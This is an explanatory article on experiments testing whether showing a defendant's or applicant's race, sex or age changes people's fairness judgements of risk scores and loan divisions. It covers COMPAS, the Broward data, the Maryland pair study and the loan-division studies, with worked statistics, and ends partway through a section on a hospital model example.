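# Does showing a person's race, sex or age change how people judge algorithmic decisions?

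## What does it mean to show a demographic feature, and what is then measured?

A risk score is an algorithm's estimate of how likely a defendant is to be arrested again or to miss a court date. Courts and parole boards in the United States consult these scores when deciding whether to release someone before trial, what sentence to impose, and whether to grant parole. A person still makes the decision, usually reading the score beside other facts about the defendant, which may include race, sex or age. Researchers have run experiments that add or remove these demographic details and record whether people's judgements change. Most of the experiments concern criminal defendants, and a few concern loan or job applicants. The results can help designers decide whether to show race, sex and age on screens that people use to check an algorithm for unfairness.

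### Risk scores and the Broward County data

Two prominent American tools are the Public Safety Assessment and COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and algorithms, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) conclude that most tools in use rest on older statistics, roughly a weighted sum of facts such as age, current charge and criminal record. Public debate nevertheless often treats the Public Safety Assessment and COMPAS as artificial intelligence. The tools predict moderately well. A common measure of accuracy is the chance that a tool ranks a randomly chosen reoffender above a randomly chosen non-reoffender, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a survey that put six pretrial tools between 0.64 and 0.73.

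The information shown to a judge can be very simple. *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (Bradley, 2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court's ruling on the use of COMPAS at sentencing, describes a chart with three bars, for pretrial, general and violent recidivism, each on a scale from one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three, and the trial judge gave the assessment as one reason for ruling out probation. The Supreme Court allowed this because the score had not determined the outcome. It also required every report containing a COMPAS score to carry written cautions, among them that some studies had raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately place minority offenders in the higher-risk classes.

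Many of the experiments use data on defendants from Broward County, Florida. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of all 18,610 people assessed there in 2013 and 2014 through a public records request, as described in its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Its reporters kept the 11,757 pretrial cases, matched them to court records by name and date of birth, and counted a new arrest within two years as recidivism. COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". The published records include race, sex, age, charge, earlier offences, score and outcome, so an experimenter can show a real profile and already know whether the person was arrested again. The records do not capture unreported crimes. Researchers still use the data a decade later. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) derived parole candidates from them in *Fairness Explanations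 Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, and Shah (2026) used them in *Elicited Adaptation* to ask which defendants people regard as similar.

The same records started a long dispute in May 2016, when ProPublica's *Machine Bias* alleged that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among people with no new arrest, 45% of Black defendants but 23% of white defendants had received a medium or high score. Among people with a new arrest, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had received a low score. The vendor, Northpointe (now equivant), "unequivocally" rejected the charge. It argued in its *Response to ProPublica* that the reporters had chosen statistics that ignore the groups' different rates of reoffending, and that the scales were equally accurate for both groups. ProPublica answered that Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher score after it adjusted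 for reoffending, criminal history, age and sex.

### Shown features and model inputs

A *shown feature* is one that the person judging can see, and a *model input* is one that the algorithm uses to compute its output. A feature can be one without being the other. For example, the COMPAS questionnaire has no question about race, as ProPublica noted, but the Broward records list race, so an experimenter can show it next to the score.

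Daniel Reed, an invented defendant, is 24 years old, Black and charged with theft, and he has two earlier arrests. One model uses his charge, arrests and age, and gives him a score of 6. Another also uses his race, and gives him a score of 7.

| | Model uses race (score 7) | Model does not use race (score 6) |
|---|---|---|
| **Screen shows race** | The reader sees "Black" beside a score that race helped to raise | The reader sees "Black" beside a score that race did not enter |
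| **Screen hides race** | The reader sees a 7 and has no sign that race raised it | The reader sees a 6, and race is in neither place |

When a profile shows race, a reader cannot tell from the profile alone whether the model used race to produce the score. Someone who sees "Black" next to a score may well assume that it did and may call the score unfair for that reason, which would be a mistake if the model ignores race. If the model uses race but the profile omits it, the same reader would object if they knew, but the profile gives them no sign of it. Even when race is left out of both the profile and the model, it can affect the score through proxy features, which are facts that carry information about race. Tim Brennan, a founder of Northpointe, told ProPublica that it is hard to build a score without items that correlate with race, such as poverty and joblessness, and that leaving them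 out reduces accuracy. Readers can use proxies too, since a first name usually reveals a defendant's sex.

It can be hard to tell which column a real tool belongs in. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi state that risk assessment instruments do not use race or gender as predictors, but the Loomis case suggests that COMPAS does use gender. Loomis argued that the tool treats gender as a cause of crime. Wisconsin replied that men and women get the same assessment and that the tool then compares each offender with a reference group of the same gender. The court could not examine the formula because it was a trade secret, and Bradley did not settle which account was right. The ruling accepts that COMPAS uses gender in some way and holds that this "promotes accuracy". Reading the questionnaire would not have settled the dispute either, because most of the 137 items identify an offender's needs and play no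 part in predicting risk, according to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*.

Showing a feature also differs from changing its value. Daish and colleagues made four versions of each criminal history, attributing it to a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman. They did this because race and criminal history are correlated in the original records, and participants could have learned that correlation from the sample. This design tests whether people treat Black and white candidates with identical records differently. Every profile includes a race label, however, so measuring the effect of showing race would require some participants to see a profile without one. The strongest designs vary both whether race is shown and which race it is, because an average over all defendants can hide opposite effects. If the label lowers predictions for Black defendants by five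 points and raises them for white defendants by five, the overall effect is zero even though the gap between the groups has changed by ten points.

### Four outcomes and their directions

Experiments on shown features record at least four different things, and reports of them often run these together.

A *fairness rating* is a participant's judgment of how fair a score, a decision or a whole system is, given either as "fair" or "unfair" or as a point on a scale. A *prediction* is the participant's own estimate of what the defendant will do. *Agreement with the algorithm* is how closely the participant's answer matches the tool's, or how far the participant moves towards the tool's answer after seeing it. *Approval of the feature as an input* is the participant's answer to a general question, such as whether a model should use race, which need not concern a particular defendant.

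Predicting what a person will do is also different from deciding how to treat them. A judge may release Reed despite thinking he is likely to be arrested again, or jail him to deter others despite thinking he is harmless. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi organize their review around this distinction. Daish and colleagues asked participants to grant or deny parole rather than make a prediction, reasoning that the two tasks differ.

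The meaning of an effect's direction depends on the outcome measured. A lower prediction is more lenient toward the defendant. A lower fairness rating is more critical of the algorithm, but it doesn't measure leniency toward the defendant. Agreeing with the algorithm is harsh when its score is high and lenient when its score is low. Approval measures how far people accept or reject an input to the algorithm.

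Suppose a participant sees Reed's profile without his race, together with a tool's estimate that he has a 70% chance of a new arrest. She puts the chance at 60% and rates the tool's estimate 5 out of 7 for fairness. Now suppose the screen had also said "Black". She reflects that police may stop young Black men more often than others, so his two arrests are weaker evidence than they looked. She puts the chance at 45% and rates the tool's estimate 3 out of 7. Seeing Reed's race has made her more lenient towards him and more likely to call the estimate unfair, and it has moved her own estimate further from the tool's. If the tool had said 40%, the same drop from 60% to 45% would have moved her closer to it. Whether or not she saw his race, she would have answered "no" if asked whether a model should use race. An experimenter who recorded only that answer would have reported no effect. One who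 recorded only fairness ratings might have reported that showing race made people more negative, which readers could take to mean more negative about Reed.

Agreement also depends on when people see the score. If they see it before forming a view, their view tends to move towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A study that shows the score first therefore measures something somewhat different from a study that shows it after people have formed a view.

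Studies also differ in how they measure fairness. Starke, Baleis and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, reviewed 39 empirical studies, eleven of them on criminal justice, and found that researchers varied widely in what they meant by fairness and how they asked about it.

### Kinds of fairness and kinds of error

*Individual fairness* is the principle that similar people should receive similar outcomes. In Shah's version, |h(x) − h(x′)| ≤ ε whenever d(x, x′) ≤ 1, where h(x) is a person's score, d(x, x′) is the distance between two people, and ε is the largest gap tolerated. Nearly all the disagreement is about how to define d. If age does not count towards similarity, it is unfair to give a 20-year-old and a 45-year-old with the same record scores that differ by more than ε, but if age does count, those scores may be allowed.

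People can compare only the details they see on the screen, so showing a demographic feature can affect their judgements. Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, tested this idea using pairs of Maryland defendants with closely matching records but opposite predictions.

Nguyen and colleagues, like many computer scientists, use *procedural fairness* to mean whether people find it permissible for a model to use a given feature. Starke and colleagues point out that social scientists also use the term to cover whether a procedure is consistent and whether anyone can have a decision revoked. Asking people whether they approve of a model's inputs measures only the narrower sense.

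*Group fairness* compares rates across groups. Demographic parity, for example, requires equal shares of favourable outcomes. Other versions compare error rates, two of which recur throughout the debate. The *false positive rate* is the share the tool marked as high risk among people who did not reoffend. The *false negative rate* is the share it marked as low risk among people who did reoffend. An example with twenty invented defendants, ten in each of two groups, shows how these rates work.

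| | New arrest, high score | New arrest, low score | No new arrest, high score | No new arrest, low score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Group A** | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Group B** | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

In group A, two of the four people with no new arrest had a high score, so the false positive rate is 2/4, or 50%. In group B it is 1/6, or about 17%. Two of the six people in group A with a new arrest had a low score, so the false negative rate is 2/6, or about 33%. In group B it is 2/4, or 50%. By these measures the tool is harder on group A. But in both groups, two thirds of the people with high scores had a new arrest (four of six in group A and two of three in group B). Statisticians call this property *predictive parity*, and by that measure the tool treats the groups alike.

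Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that this conflict is a matter of arithmetic. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, PPV the share of high scorers who reoffend, and FPR and FNR the two error rates. Then

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

For group A this gives 1.5 × 0.5 × 0.667 = 0.5, and for group B 0.667 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.17, as in the table. If two groups have the same PPV but different p, at least one of their error rates must differ. In the Broward data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. ProPublica had measured error rates and Northpointe had measured predictive parity, and both could be right about their numbers. The formula can't be used to decide which measure matters more, because that is a moral question.

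An error rate is calculated over a group of cases, so telling a participant that Reed is Black does not tell her how often the tool errs for Black defendants. She may already have a belief about that from the news.

### How the experiments compare screens

In a *between-subjects* experiment, each participant sees one randomly chosen version of the screen, and the researcher compares the groups. Nguyen and colleagues chose this design so that what a participant learned from one version could not affect their answers to another. The design adds noise because the groups consist of different people, some of whom judge more strictly than others.

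In a *within-subjects* experiment, each participant works under every version and is compared with themselves, which removes much of that noise, so the study needs fewer participants. Daish and colleagues took 48 people through three conditions: no help, recommendations from an AI system, and recommendations with a picture of the system's possible ethnic bias. They varied the order so that practice and fatigue would not favour one condition. But someone who judges Reed without a race label and then with one can guess what the study is about, and may give the same answer the second time to avoid looking prejudiced. This problem is specific to race, and varying the order does not remove it.

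Either design can produce a null result, meaning a difference too small to distinguish from chance. How much that tells us depends on the confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. Suppose that 100 people judge a score without the race label and 100 with it, and that 54% of the first group and 56% of the second call it fair. The 95% interval for this two-point difference runs from about −12 to +16 percentage points, so the study has not ruled out a large effect in either direction. With 4,000 people in each group and the same percentages, the interval runs from about −0.2 to +4.2 points. This is still a null result, but it supports the claim that the label changes fairness ratings very little.

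Counting ratings can overstate a study's sample size. If 100 people each rate ten scores, the study has 1,000 ratings but far fewer independent ones, since a person inclined to say "fair" will say it repeatedly. If any two ratings by the same person have a correlation of 0.2, the 1,000 ratings provide about as much information on a between-subjects difference as 1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.2), or roughly 357, independent ratings. The correct confidence interval is then about 1.7 times as wide as one that treats every rating as coming from a separate person.

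## Does showing race, sex or age make a risk score seem fairer?

Nguyen and colleagues ran the most direct test. They showed 234 people in the United States pairs of defendants with similar criminal records, one labeled low-risk and the other high-risk, and asked whether the difference was fair. Some participants saw only the defendants' criminal history, while others also saw their race, sex or age. The share of "fair" votes was between 54% and 59% in every group, and none of the differences between groups was statistically significant. But the experiment was too small to rule out a shift of several percentage points, and participants' written reasons suggest that they used age differently from race.

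### The pairs and the question

The defendants came from a database of 4.4 million District Court and 700,000 Circuit Court cases in Maryland. After cleaning the data, the researchers had about 25,000 people with an arrest between 2016 and 2018. They trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict from four years of history whether each person would be arrested for a violent offence within the next year. To turn the model's scores, which range from 0 to 1, into labels, they based a cut-off on a Department of Justice report, which found that courts had released 62% of felony defendants before trial between 1990 and 2004. They assumed that the other 38% had counted as high-risk, so they set the cut-off at the 62nd percentile of felony defendants' scores, roughly 0.40.

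They then picked 14 pairs of real defendants whose criminal histories closely matched but who fell on opposite sides of that line. Every participant judged all 14 pairs. Participants saw only the labels, not the scores, so they could not tell whether two defendants' scores were far apart or as close as 0.39 and 0.41.

The researchers assigned each participant at random to one of four arms. A participant in the race arm saw this pair:

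| | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Model's label** | Low-risk | High-risk |
| **Class of current charge** | Non-felony | Non-felony |
| **Type of current offence** | Violent | Violent |
| **Previous arrests** | 15 (35th percentile) | 15 (35th percentile) |
| **Previous convictions** | 1 (26th percentile) | 2 (39th percentile) |
| **Race** | Black | White |

The two records above differ by one conviction. Participants judged whether the high-risk label for Person 2 was fair or unfair, given the low-risk label for Person 1. The control arm left out the last row. In one of the other two arms, that row gave each person's sex, and in the other it gave an age band such as 18 to 22. The screen didn't show whether the model used race, so the experiment tests only the effect of showing race.

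A "fair" vote here accepts that two similar people received opposite labels. Nguyen and colleagues use the idea of individual fairness to count such votes against a proposed rule for deciding which defendants are similar. If the rule is good, people should object when one of two defendants it ranks as highly similar gets "low" and the other gets "high". The researchers call the total number of "fair" votes the rule's "badness". If "fair" votes became more common once race was visible, they would infer that race distracts people from real similarity and that the rule should leave it out.

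That inference is open to doubt because in 10 of the 14 pairs the two defendants differed in race, sex and age all at once (a Black man of 41 to 46 and a white woman of 18 to 22, for instance). A rule that gave weight to age would probably not have matched those two people, so a participant who sees their ages and votes "fair" may be applying the rule correctly. The comparison between arms is still a sound test of how votes on a fixed set of pairs change when one demographic fact appears on the screen.

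Participants could also vote "unfair" because they wanted harsher ratings, as when one in the sex arm wrote that "Both should be high risk".

The participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. All lived in the United States, spoke English and had a bachelor's degree, so they were better educated than the public, and they were not judges. They earned $3.70 for a task that took a median of 18.5 minutes. To encourage care, the researchers also offered a bonus for votes in line with "common sense". The bonus may have shrunk any effect of the race label, because participants who expected most people to call race irrelevant had a reason to vote as if it were, whatever their own reaction.

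### How large an effect the votes leave open

The table shows the votes and, for each label, the difference from the control arm in percentage points. The two right-hand columns give 95% confidence intervals for that difference, each under a different assumption about how similar one person's votes are to each other.

| Arm | People | Votes | "Fair" votes | Difference from control | Interval if votes are independent | Interval if one person's votes correlate at 0.2 |
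|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Control** | 61 | 854 | 461 (53.98%) | | | |
| **Race** | 57 | 798 | 446 (55.89%) | +1.9 | −2.9 to +6.7 | −7.2 to +11.0 |
| **Age** | 60 | 840 | 491 (58.45%) | +4.5 | −0.2 to +9.2 | −4.5 to +13.4 |
| **Sex** | 56 | 784 | 425 (54.2%) | +0.2 | −4.6 to +5.1 | −8.9 to +9.4 |

Nguyen and colleagues compared the arms with chi-square tests, which measure how far the counts are from those expected if the rates were equal. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the label had no effect. Against the control arm, the p-value was 0.44 for race, 0.93 for sex and 0.064 for age, all above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Four arms make six possible comparisons, and making more comparisons increases the probability of a low p-value by chance, so the researchers multiplied each p-value by six (the Bonferroni correction).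 This raised the p-value for age to 0.38 and those for race and sex to the maximum of 1.

The intervals are more informative than the tests, and they take only a few steps to calculate. For age, the difference is 0.5845 − 0.5398 = 0.0447. Its standard error, the typical size of chance variation in that difference, is

√(0.5398 × 0.4602 / 854 + 0.5845 × 0.4155 / 840) = 0.0241.

The interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from −0.2 to +9.2 points.

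This calculation treats the 840 votes in the age arm as independent, although 60 people cast 14 each. If two votes by the same person have a correlation of ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + 13ρ). Nguyen and colleagues do not report ρ. A value of 0.2 is a plausible guess for repeated judgements of the same kind, and it would make every interval 1.9 times as wide. At 0.1 the factor is 1.5, and the interval for age runs from −2.7 to +11.6. The chi-square p-value for age rises from 0.06 to about 0.22 at a correlation of 0.1 and 0.33 at 0.2, which makes it weaker evidence of a difference. The researchers also fitted a mixed-effects regression, which can allow for repeated votes. It showed no significant difference either, but they report no estimates from it.

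Everyone judged the same 14 pairs, so differences in how unfair the pairs seem add no noise to the comparison. The true intervals could therefore be somewhat narrower than those in the table.

Even so, the race result is consistent with a label making unequal outcomes look anywhere from 7 points less fair to 11 points fairer. With a correlation of 0.2, and before any correction for multiple tests, a label's true effect had to be about 13 points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus 3 points would have required roughly 540 people in each arm, about nine times the actual number.

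Nguyen and colleagues are careful to say only that they found no statistical evidence that the labels worsen judgement. They rely on this finding more heavily when they recommend that fairness checks take sex into account, partly because showing sex had no significant effect. An interval from −9 to +9 points gives that argument little support.

### What people wrote about race, sex and age

Nguyen and colleagues let participants explain any vote in writing and paid bonuses for explanations. A label might not change the vote count because people refuse to think about it, or because they think about it and find that it changes nothing. The researchers read the explanations to tell these apart. From the three arms with a label, they took the explanations containing the word "race", "sex" or "age" and dropped duplicates from the same person. They then coded each one by hand according to whether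 the writer used the feature to justify the vote or set it aside.

| Label shown | Reasons | "Fair", used the feature | "Fair", set it aside | "Unfair", used the feature | "Unfair", set it aside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Race** | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 (15.4%) | 11 (84.6%) |
| **Sex** | 21 | 3 (14.3%) | 3 (14.3%) | 4 (19.0%) | 11 (52.4%) |
| **Age** | 66 | 41 (62.1%) | 4 (6.1%) | 11 (16.7%) | 10 (15.1%) |

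People who mentioned race nearly always did so to dismiss it. "Race shouldn't be a factor in deciding," one wrote, after noting that the two defendants were almost equal. Sex was also dismissed in two thirds of the reasons that mentioned it. But age affected the writer's judgement in 52 of the 66 reasons that mentioned it, and 41 of those supported a "fair" vote. The usual argument was that a younger person deserves a higher risk label because they are less mature and have more years ahead in which to offend.

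Age came up often in people's reasons but had little effect on their votes. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that showing age did not necessarily create "fair" votes, but prompted people who were already voting "fair" to "think out loud". Someone who would have accepted the unequal labels anyway, because of an extra conviction, now also gives age as a reason. The researchers see this as a benefit because it makes the judgement more transparent.

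The numbers fit equally well with a real effect of age on votes that the experiment was too small to confirm. If all 41 of those votes would have been "unfair" without the age label, and all 11 votes where age supported "unfair" would have been "fair", the net change would be 30 votes out of 840, or 3.6 points. That is close to the 4.5-point difference between the arms. We can't know whether the label changed votes in this way, because nobody judged the same pair with and without it. A larger study would be more likely to find an effect for age than for either of the other two features.

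The written reasons are also a poor sample of what participants thought. All 13 that mention race accompany "unfair" votes, although 56% of the votes in that arm were "fair". A random draw of 13 votes from that arm would have included about seven "fair" ones. Participants who find the labels unfair may mention race to say that it cannot justify them. Those who vote "fair" because of an extra conviction don't need to mention race, and those who vote "fair" because of the defendant's race have good reason not to say so. The written reasons therefore show that some people reject race as a justification, but they don't rule out that others used it.

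There were also few of these reasons, with 13 for 798 votes in the race arm and 66 for 840 in the age arm. The age arm had 60 people, so at least one person gave more than one reason. Selecting by keyword would miss a participant who wrote "Black", "woman" or "younger" without naming the category. However, one of the age reasons Nguyen and colleagues quote mentions a "younger person" and an "older one" but does not contain the word "age", so they may have quoted only part of it or applied the rule loosely. They did the coding themselves and do not report how often independent coders would have agreed.

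### Opposite effects can cancel in the average

Each rate in the vote table is an average over 14 pairs, and showing race, sex or age could strongly affect votes on individual pairs without changing that average. For example, with race visible, a participant who suspects that risk scores are biased against Black defendants will object more often when the Black defendant has the high-risk label, and perhaps less often when the white defendant has it. The next table shows an invented example in which the ten mixed pairs divide evenly between these two cases.

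| Kind of pair | Number of pairs | "Fair" without race | "Fair" with race |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Black defendant high-risk, white defendant low-risk** | 5 | 54% | 44% |
| **White defendant high-risk, Black defendant low-risk** | 5 | 54% | 64% |
| **Both of the same race** | 4 | 54% | 54% |
| **All pairs** | 14 | 54% | 54% |

The label has created a 20-point difference based on who came out worse. A participant with the opposite prejudice would show the opposite pattern, so participants' responses can also cancel out within a single pair.

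The quoted reasons show that seeing the defendants' ages could make a score seem fairer or less fair, depending on the pair. Some participants thought it fair that the younger defendant had the high-risk label. Others saw a pair in which the older defendant had it, and objected that an older person had had time to reform. Both groups believed that risk falls with age, which led to "fair" votes on some pairs and "unfair" votes on others. If the younger defendant had the high-risk label in most of the ten pairs, showing age would raise the average. If Black and white defendants had it about equally often, the effects of showing race would tend to cancel out. The larger shift for age could therefore be partly due to which 14 pairs the researchers chose.

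The four pairs with matching demographics also make the average harder to interpret. Learning that two defendants are the same age removes a possible excuse for treating them differently, so the age label might lower "fair" votes on those pairs while raising them on the ten mixed pairs. If it lowered them by 10 points on each matching pair and raised them by 10 points on each mixed pair, the average would rise by 4.3 points, close to the observed 4.5. If the label had no effect on the matching pairs, the 4.5-point average would imply an average rise of 6.3 points on the mixed ones.

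Nguyen and colleagues report rates by arm but not by pair, and they do not state in how many pairs the Black, male or younger defendant had the high-risk label. The data and code in their supplement should be enough to work this out. This would be worthwhile even with so few participants, because comparing each person's votes on the two kinds of pair removes that person's general leaning towards "fair" or "unfair". With pairs divided five and five, about 60 people in each arm and a correlation of 0.2, the interval for the change in the gap would be about plus or minus 10 points, which is narrow enough to detect the 20-point gap in the invented example.

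### Later studies with similar pairs

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment as of December 2026. The closest later study is by Shah, who recruited 30 Black and 30 white respondents. Each respondent saw the risk scores for 200 pairs of similar Broward County defendants and said whether the gap between the two scores was acceptable. The profiles did not show race, so the study did not test the effect of a race label. Black respondents accepted 42% of the gaps and white respondents 50%, but each group judged pairs of defendants of its own race, so the difference could come from the pairs rather than the respondents.

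Shah's results suggest that people care about fairly small differences in score. By one estimate, the typical Black respondent was equally likely to accept or reject a gap of about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the typical white respondent a gap of about 0.06. The Maryland participants saw only "low" and "high", so they had to guess how far apart the scores were. One of them called the difference between two labels "drastic", though it may not have been. Shah's 12,000 judgements came from only 60 people, and by a stricter measure of the gap people tolerate, the interval for the difference between Black and white respondents ran from −0.035 to +0.075, which includes zero.

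*Effort-aware Fairness* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a related experiment by the Maryland team. It did not vary demographic labels either. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and showed 149 people either the yearly arrests of Maryland defendants or the yearly incomes of households. Participants rated how different two people were in their trend over time, in their total and overall, and then gave each person the risk score they considered fair. Judgments of defendants were more closely related to whether arrests were becoming more or less frequent than to the total number. Differences in trend had a correlation of 0.71 with the overall rating, compared with 0.50 for differences in total arrests. The correlations with the gap between the "fair" scores were 0.42 for trend and 0.21 for totals.

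In the experiment with demographic labels, participants saw total arrests and convictions without dates, and some used age to guess when they had happened. One argued that an older defendant's conviction should count for little because "this could have been from over 20 years ago". The conviction was almost certainly more recent, since the Maryland database covers cases from 2012 to 2020. Part of the age label's influence may therefore have come from the missing dates, and showing the dates might have reduced that influence.

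## Does it matter which group comes out ahead?

In the Maryland experiment, opposite reactions to different pairs could have cancelled out. Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem in *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*. They asked people to judge ways of dividing loan money between two applicants with different repayment records, and reported the results separately according to which applicant had the better record. Participants looked more favourably on giving everything to the better payer when that applicant was Black, and on an equal split when the better payer was white. A later sample showed the same pattern for women and men. The effect is probably real, but the researchers report no direct test of it, and it may not carry over to decisions about defendants.

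### Three ways to divide $50,000

Participants read about a loan officer with $50,000 to divide between two applicants. They learned each applicant's loan repayment rate and rated the fairness of three possible divisions. "All A" gives the whole sum to the applicant with the higher repayment rate, "Equal" gives each applicant $25,000, and "Ratio" divides the money in proportion to the two rates. With rates of 70% and 40%, "Ratio" gives the applicant with the higher rate 70 / (70 + 40), or 63.6%, of the money.

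| Division | Better payer (70%) | Other applicant (40%) | Expected repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All A** | $50,000 | $0 | $35,000 |
| **Ratio** | $31,818 | $18,182 | $29,545 |
| **Equal** | $25,000 | $25,000 | $27,500 |

The last column shows each sum multiplied by the applicant's repayment rate, assuming that the rate does not depend on loan size. A lender who cared only about getting the money back would choose "All A".

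Saxena and colleagues picked these divisions to represent three definitions of fairness from computer science. *Individual fairness* requires an equal split if the two applicants count as similar. *Meritocratic fairness* forbids favouring a worse candidate over a better one, which permits all three divisions. *Calibrated fairness* requires shares in proportion to merit, so it permits only "Ratio". The researchers simplified this last definition. In the original, each applicant's share is proportional to the chance that they repay while the other does not. If the repayments are independent, that chance is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 for the better payer and 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 for the other applicant, so the better payer would get about $38,900.

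Each participant saw one of four pairs of rates: 55% and 50%, 70% and 40%, 90% and 10%, or 100% and 20%. With rates of 55% and 50%, "Ratio" gives $26,190 and $23,810, which is nearly an equal split. With 90% and 10%, it gives $45,000 and $5,000, which is nearly "All A".

The researchers ran three studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and paid $0.20 for each response. In March 2018, 200 people judged applicants whose race and gender they did not know. A month later, 1,800 other people judged a Black man and a white man, and the researchers randomly assigned which of the two had the higher repayment rate. In early 2019, another 1,800 people judged a white man and a white woman.

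### How race and gender changed the ratings

"Ratio" was the most popular division overall. In all three studies, participants rated it fairer than "Equal" for every pair of rates except 55% and 50%, whichever applicant was ahead. Race and gender affected how participants compared the two extreme divisions, "All A" and "Equal". The table shows which of the two they rated significantly fairer.

| Repayment rates | No race or gender shown | White man ahead of Black man, or man ahead of woman | Black man ahead of white man, or woman ahead of man |
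|---|---|---|---|
| **55% and 50%** | Equal | Equal | Equal |
| **70% and 40%** | No difference reported | Equal | No difference reported |
| **90% and 10%** | All A | No difference | All A |
| **100% and 20%** | No difference | No difference | All A |

In two cases, participants leaned towards the division that was better for the Black applicant. When the rates were 70% and 40% and the white man was ahead, they preferred giving the Black man $25,000 to giving him nothing. When the rates were far apart and the Black man was ahead, they preferred giving him $50,000 to giving him $25,000.

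Comparisons between "Ratio" and "All A" show the same pattern. Participants rated "Ratio" fairer for all four pairs of rates when the white man was ahead, but only for the two closest pairs when the Black man was ahead. They also rated it fairer for all four pairs when a man was ahead of a woman, and for all but the last pair when a woman was ahead of a man.

Participants still gave great weight to repayment. When a white man had a repayment rate of 90% and a Black man had a rate of 10%, participants thought it fairer to give the white man $45,000 than to give each man $25,000.

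Saxena and colleagues take the results as evidence of support for affirmative action, but other explanations also fit. A participant might think that a Black applicant with a 90% repayment rate has shown more merit than a white applicant with the same rate, having overcome more obstacles. That participant is using race to interpret the record and need not believe that Black applicants deserve extra help. Another might rate "All A" lower when a white man is ahead because approving it would look prejudiced. Each participant judged only one pair, which made the study's purpose harder to guess, but a question that mentions little besides a Black man and a white man still gives a strong hint.

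### How far the loan results can be trusted

Saxena and colleagues call the contrast between Black and white better payers an "interaction effect", meaning that the effect of one factor depends on another. But their evidence is that a comparison was statistically significant for one group and not for the other, which does not test whether the groups differ.

One preference can be statistically significant and another not, even when the difference between them is not significant. For example, people might rate "All A" 0.5 points above "Equal" when the Black man is ahead and 0.3 points above it when the white man is ahead, with a standard error of 0.2 for each figure. The first figure is 2.5 standard errors from zero, which is significant, and the second is 1.5, which is not. But the figures differ by only 0.2 points, and the standard error of that difference is √(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.28. The difference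 is therefore about 0.7 standard errors, which could easily be chance. Testing whether the preferences differ requires comparing them directly, and Saxena and colleagues give no statistic for that comparison.

The pattern across the studies provides some indirect evidence. For both race and gender, the result depended on who was ahead in the three pairs with wider gaps in repayment, and all six contrasts favoured the applicant from the historically disadvantaged group. If neither race nor gender mattered, each contrast would have been equally likely to go either way, and all six would agree about 3% of the time (2 × (1/2)⁶). The three race contrasts alone would agree by chance a quarter of the time, so the case for an effect of race depends partly on the gender study and on the idea that people respond to both kinds of disadvantage in the same way.

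The studies are weaker evidence about the effect of showing race at all. The researchers randomised which man was ahead, but not whether participants saw race. Participants who weren't shown race came from a separate sample recruited a month earlier. They also did not know the applicants' gender, while participants in the race study knew that both were men, so knowing gender could also explain any difference between the samples.

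The study that showed race had nine times as many participants as the one that didn't. If participants were spread evenly, about 50 people judged each pair of rates when race wasn't shown, and about 225 judged each combination of rates and racial order when it was. Estimates from the smaller groups have standard errors about twice as large (√(225/50) = 2.1). This could explain why, with rates of 100% and 20%, participants rated "All A" significantly fairer than "Equal" with a Black man ahead but not when race wasn't shown.

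For 90% and 10%, the small group that wasn't shown race significantly preferred "All A", while the much larger group that saw a white man ahead did not, so sample size cannot explain the difference. Seeing that the better payer was white may have made it seem less fair to give him everything, or the small group's result could have been a fluke. To find out which, researchers would need to randomly assign people to three versions of one study: race hidden, Black man ahead and white man ahead.

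Even a well-established effect on loans might not apply to bail. A loan officer can give an applicant 64% of the money, but a judge must either release a defendant or detain them. The nearest equivalent of "Ratio" would be a lottery, which few people would accept in court. Without "Ratio", the compromise participants liked best, race might influence their decisions either more or less. The loan was also a fixed sum, so giving one applicant more meant giving the other less, whereas a judge can release both defendants or detain both. Saxena and colleagues warn that results about divisible goods may not hold elsewhere and suggest bail as a setting for further work.

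The loan experiment also presented the repayment rates to participants as facts about the applicants. People often question a risk score, for instance because they distrust the arrest records behind it, but participants had no similar reason to distrust a low repayment rate.

### Do people accept unequal results when groups differ?

Differences in repayment records can justify giving individual applicants unequal loans. Groups can also differ in their *base rates*, such as the share of each group that reoffends. Unequal base rates usually lead to unequal error rates, as in the COMPAS dispute, even if a model applies the same rule to everyone. Statisticians call this the problem of *infra-marginality*. People then have to decide whether the unequal error rates are unfair or simply follow from the difference between the groups.

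Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, studied this question with a fictional hospital that uses a model to detect cancer in patients of "Race A" and "Race B". They used invented labels to keep out associations with real groups. In one question, a model trained only on Race A was 88% accurate, a model trained only on Race B was 78% accurate, and the hospital had three times as much training data for Race A. Participants then rated three models trained on both groups, from 1 (most unfair) to 7 (most fair):

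| Model | Accuracy for Race A | Accuracy for Race B |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal at the higher level** | 88% | 88% |
| **Equal at the average** | 83% | 83% |
| **Gap preserved** | 88% | 78% |

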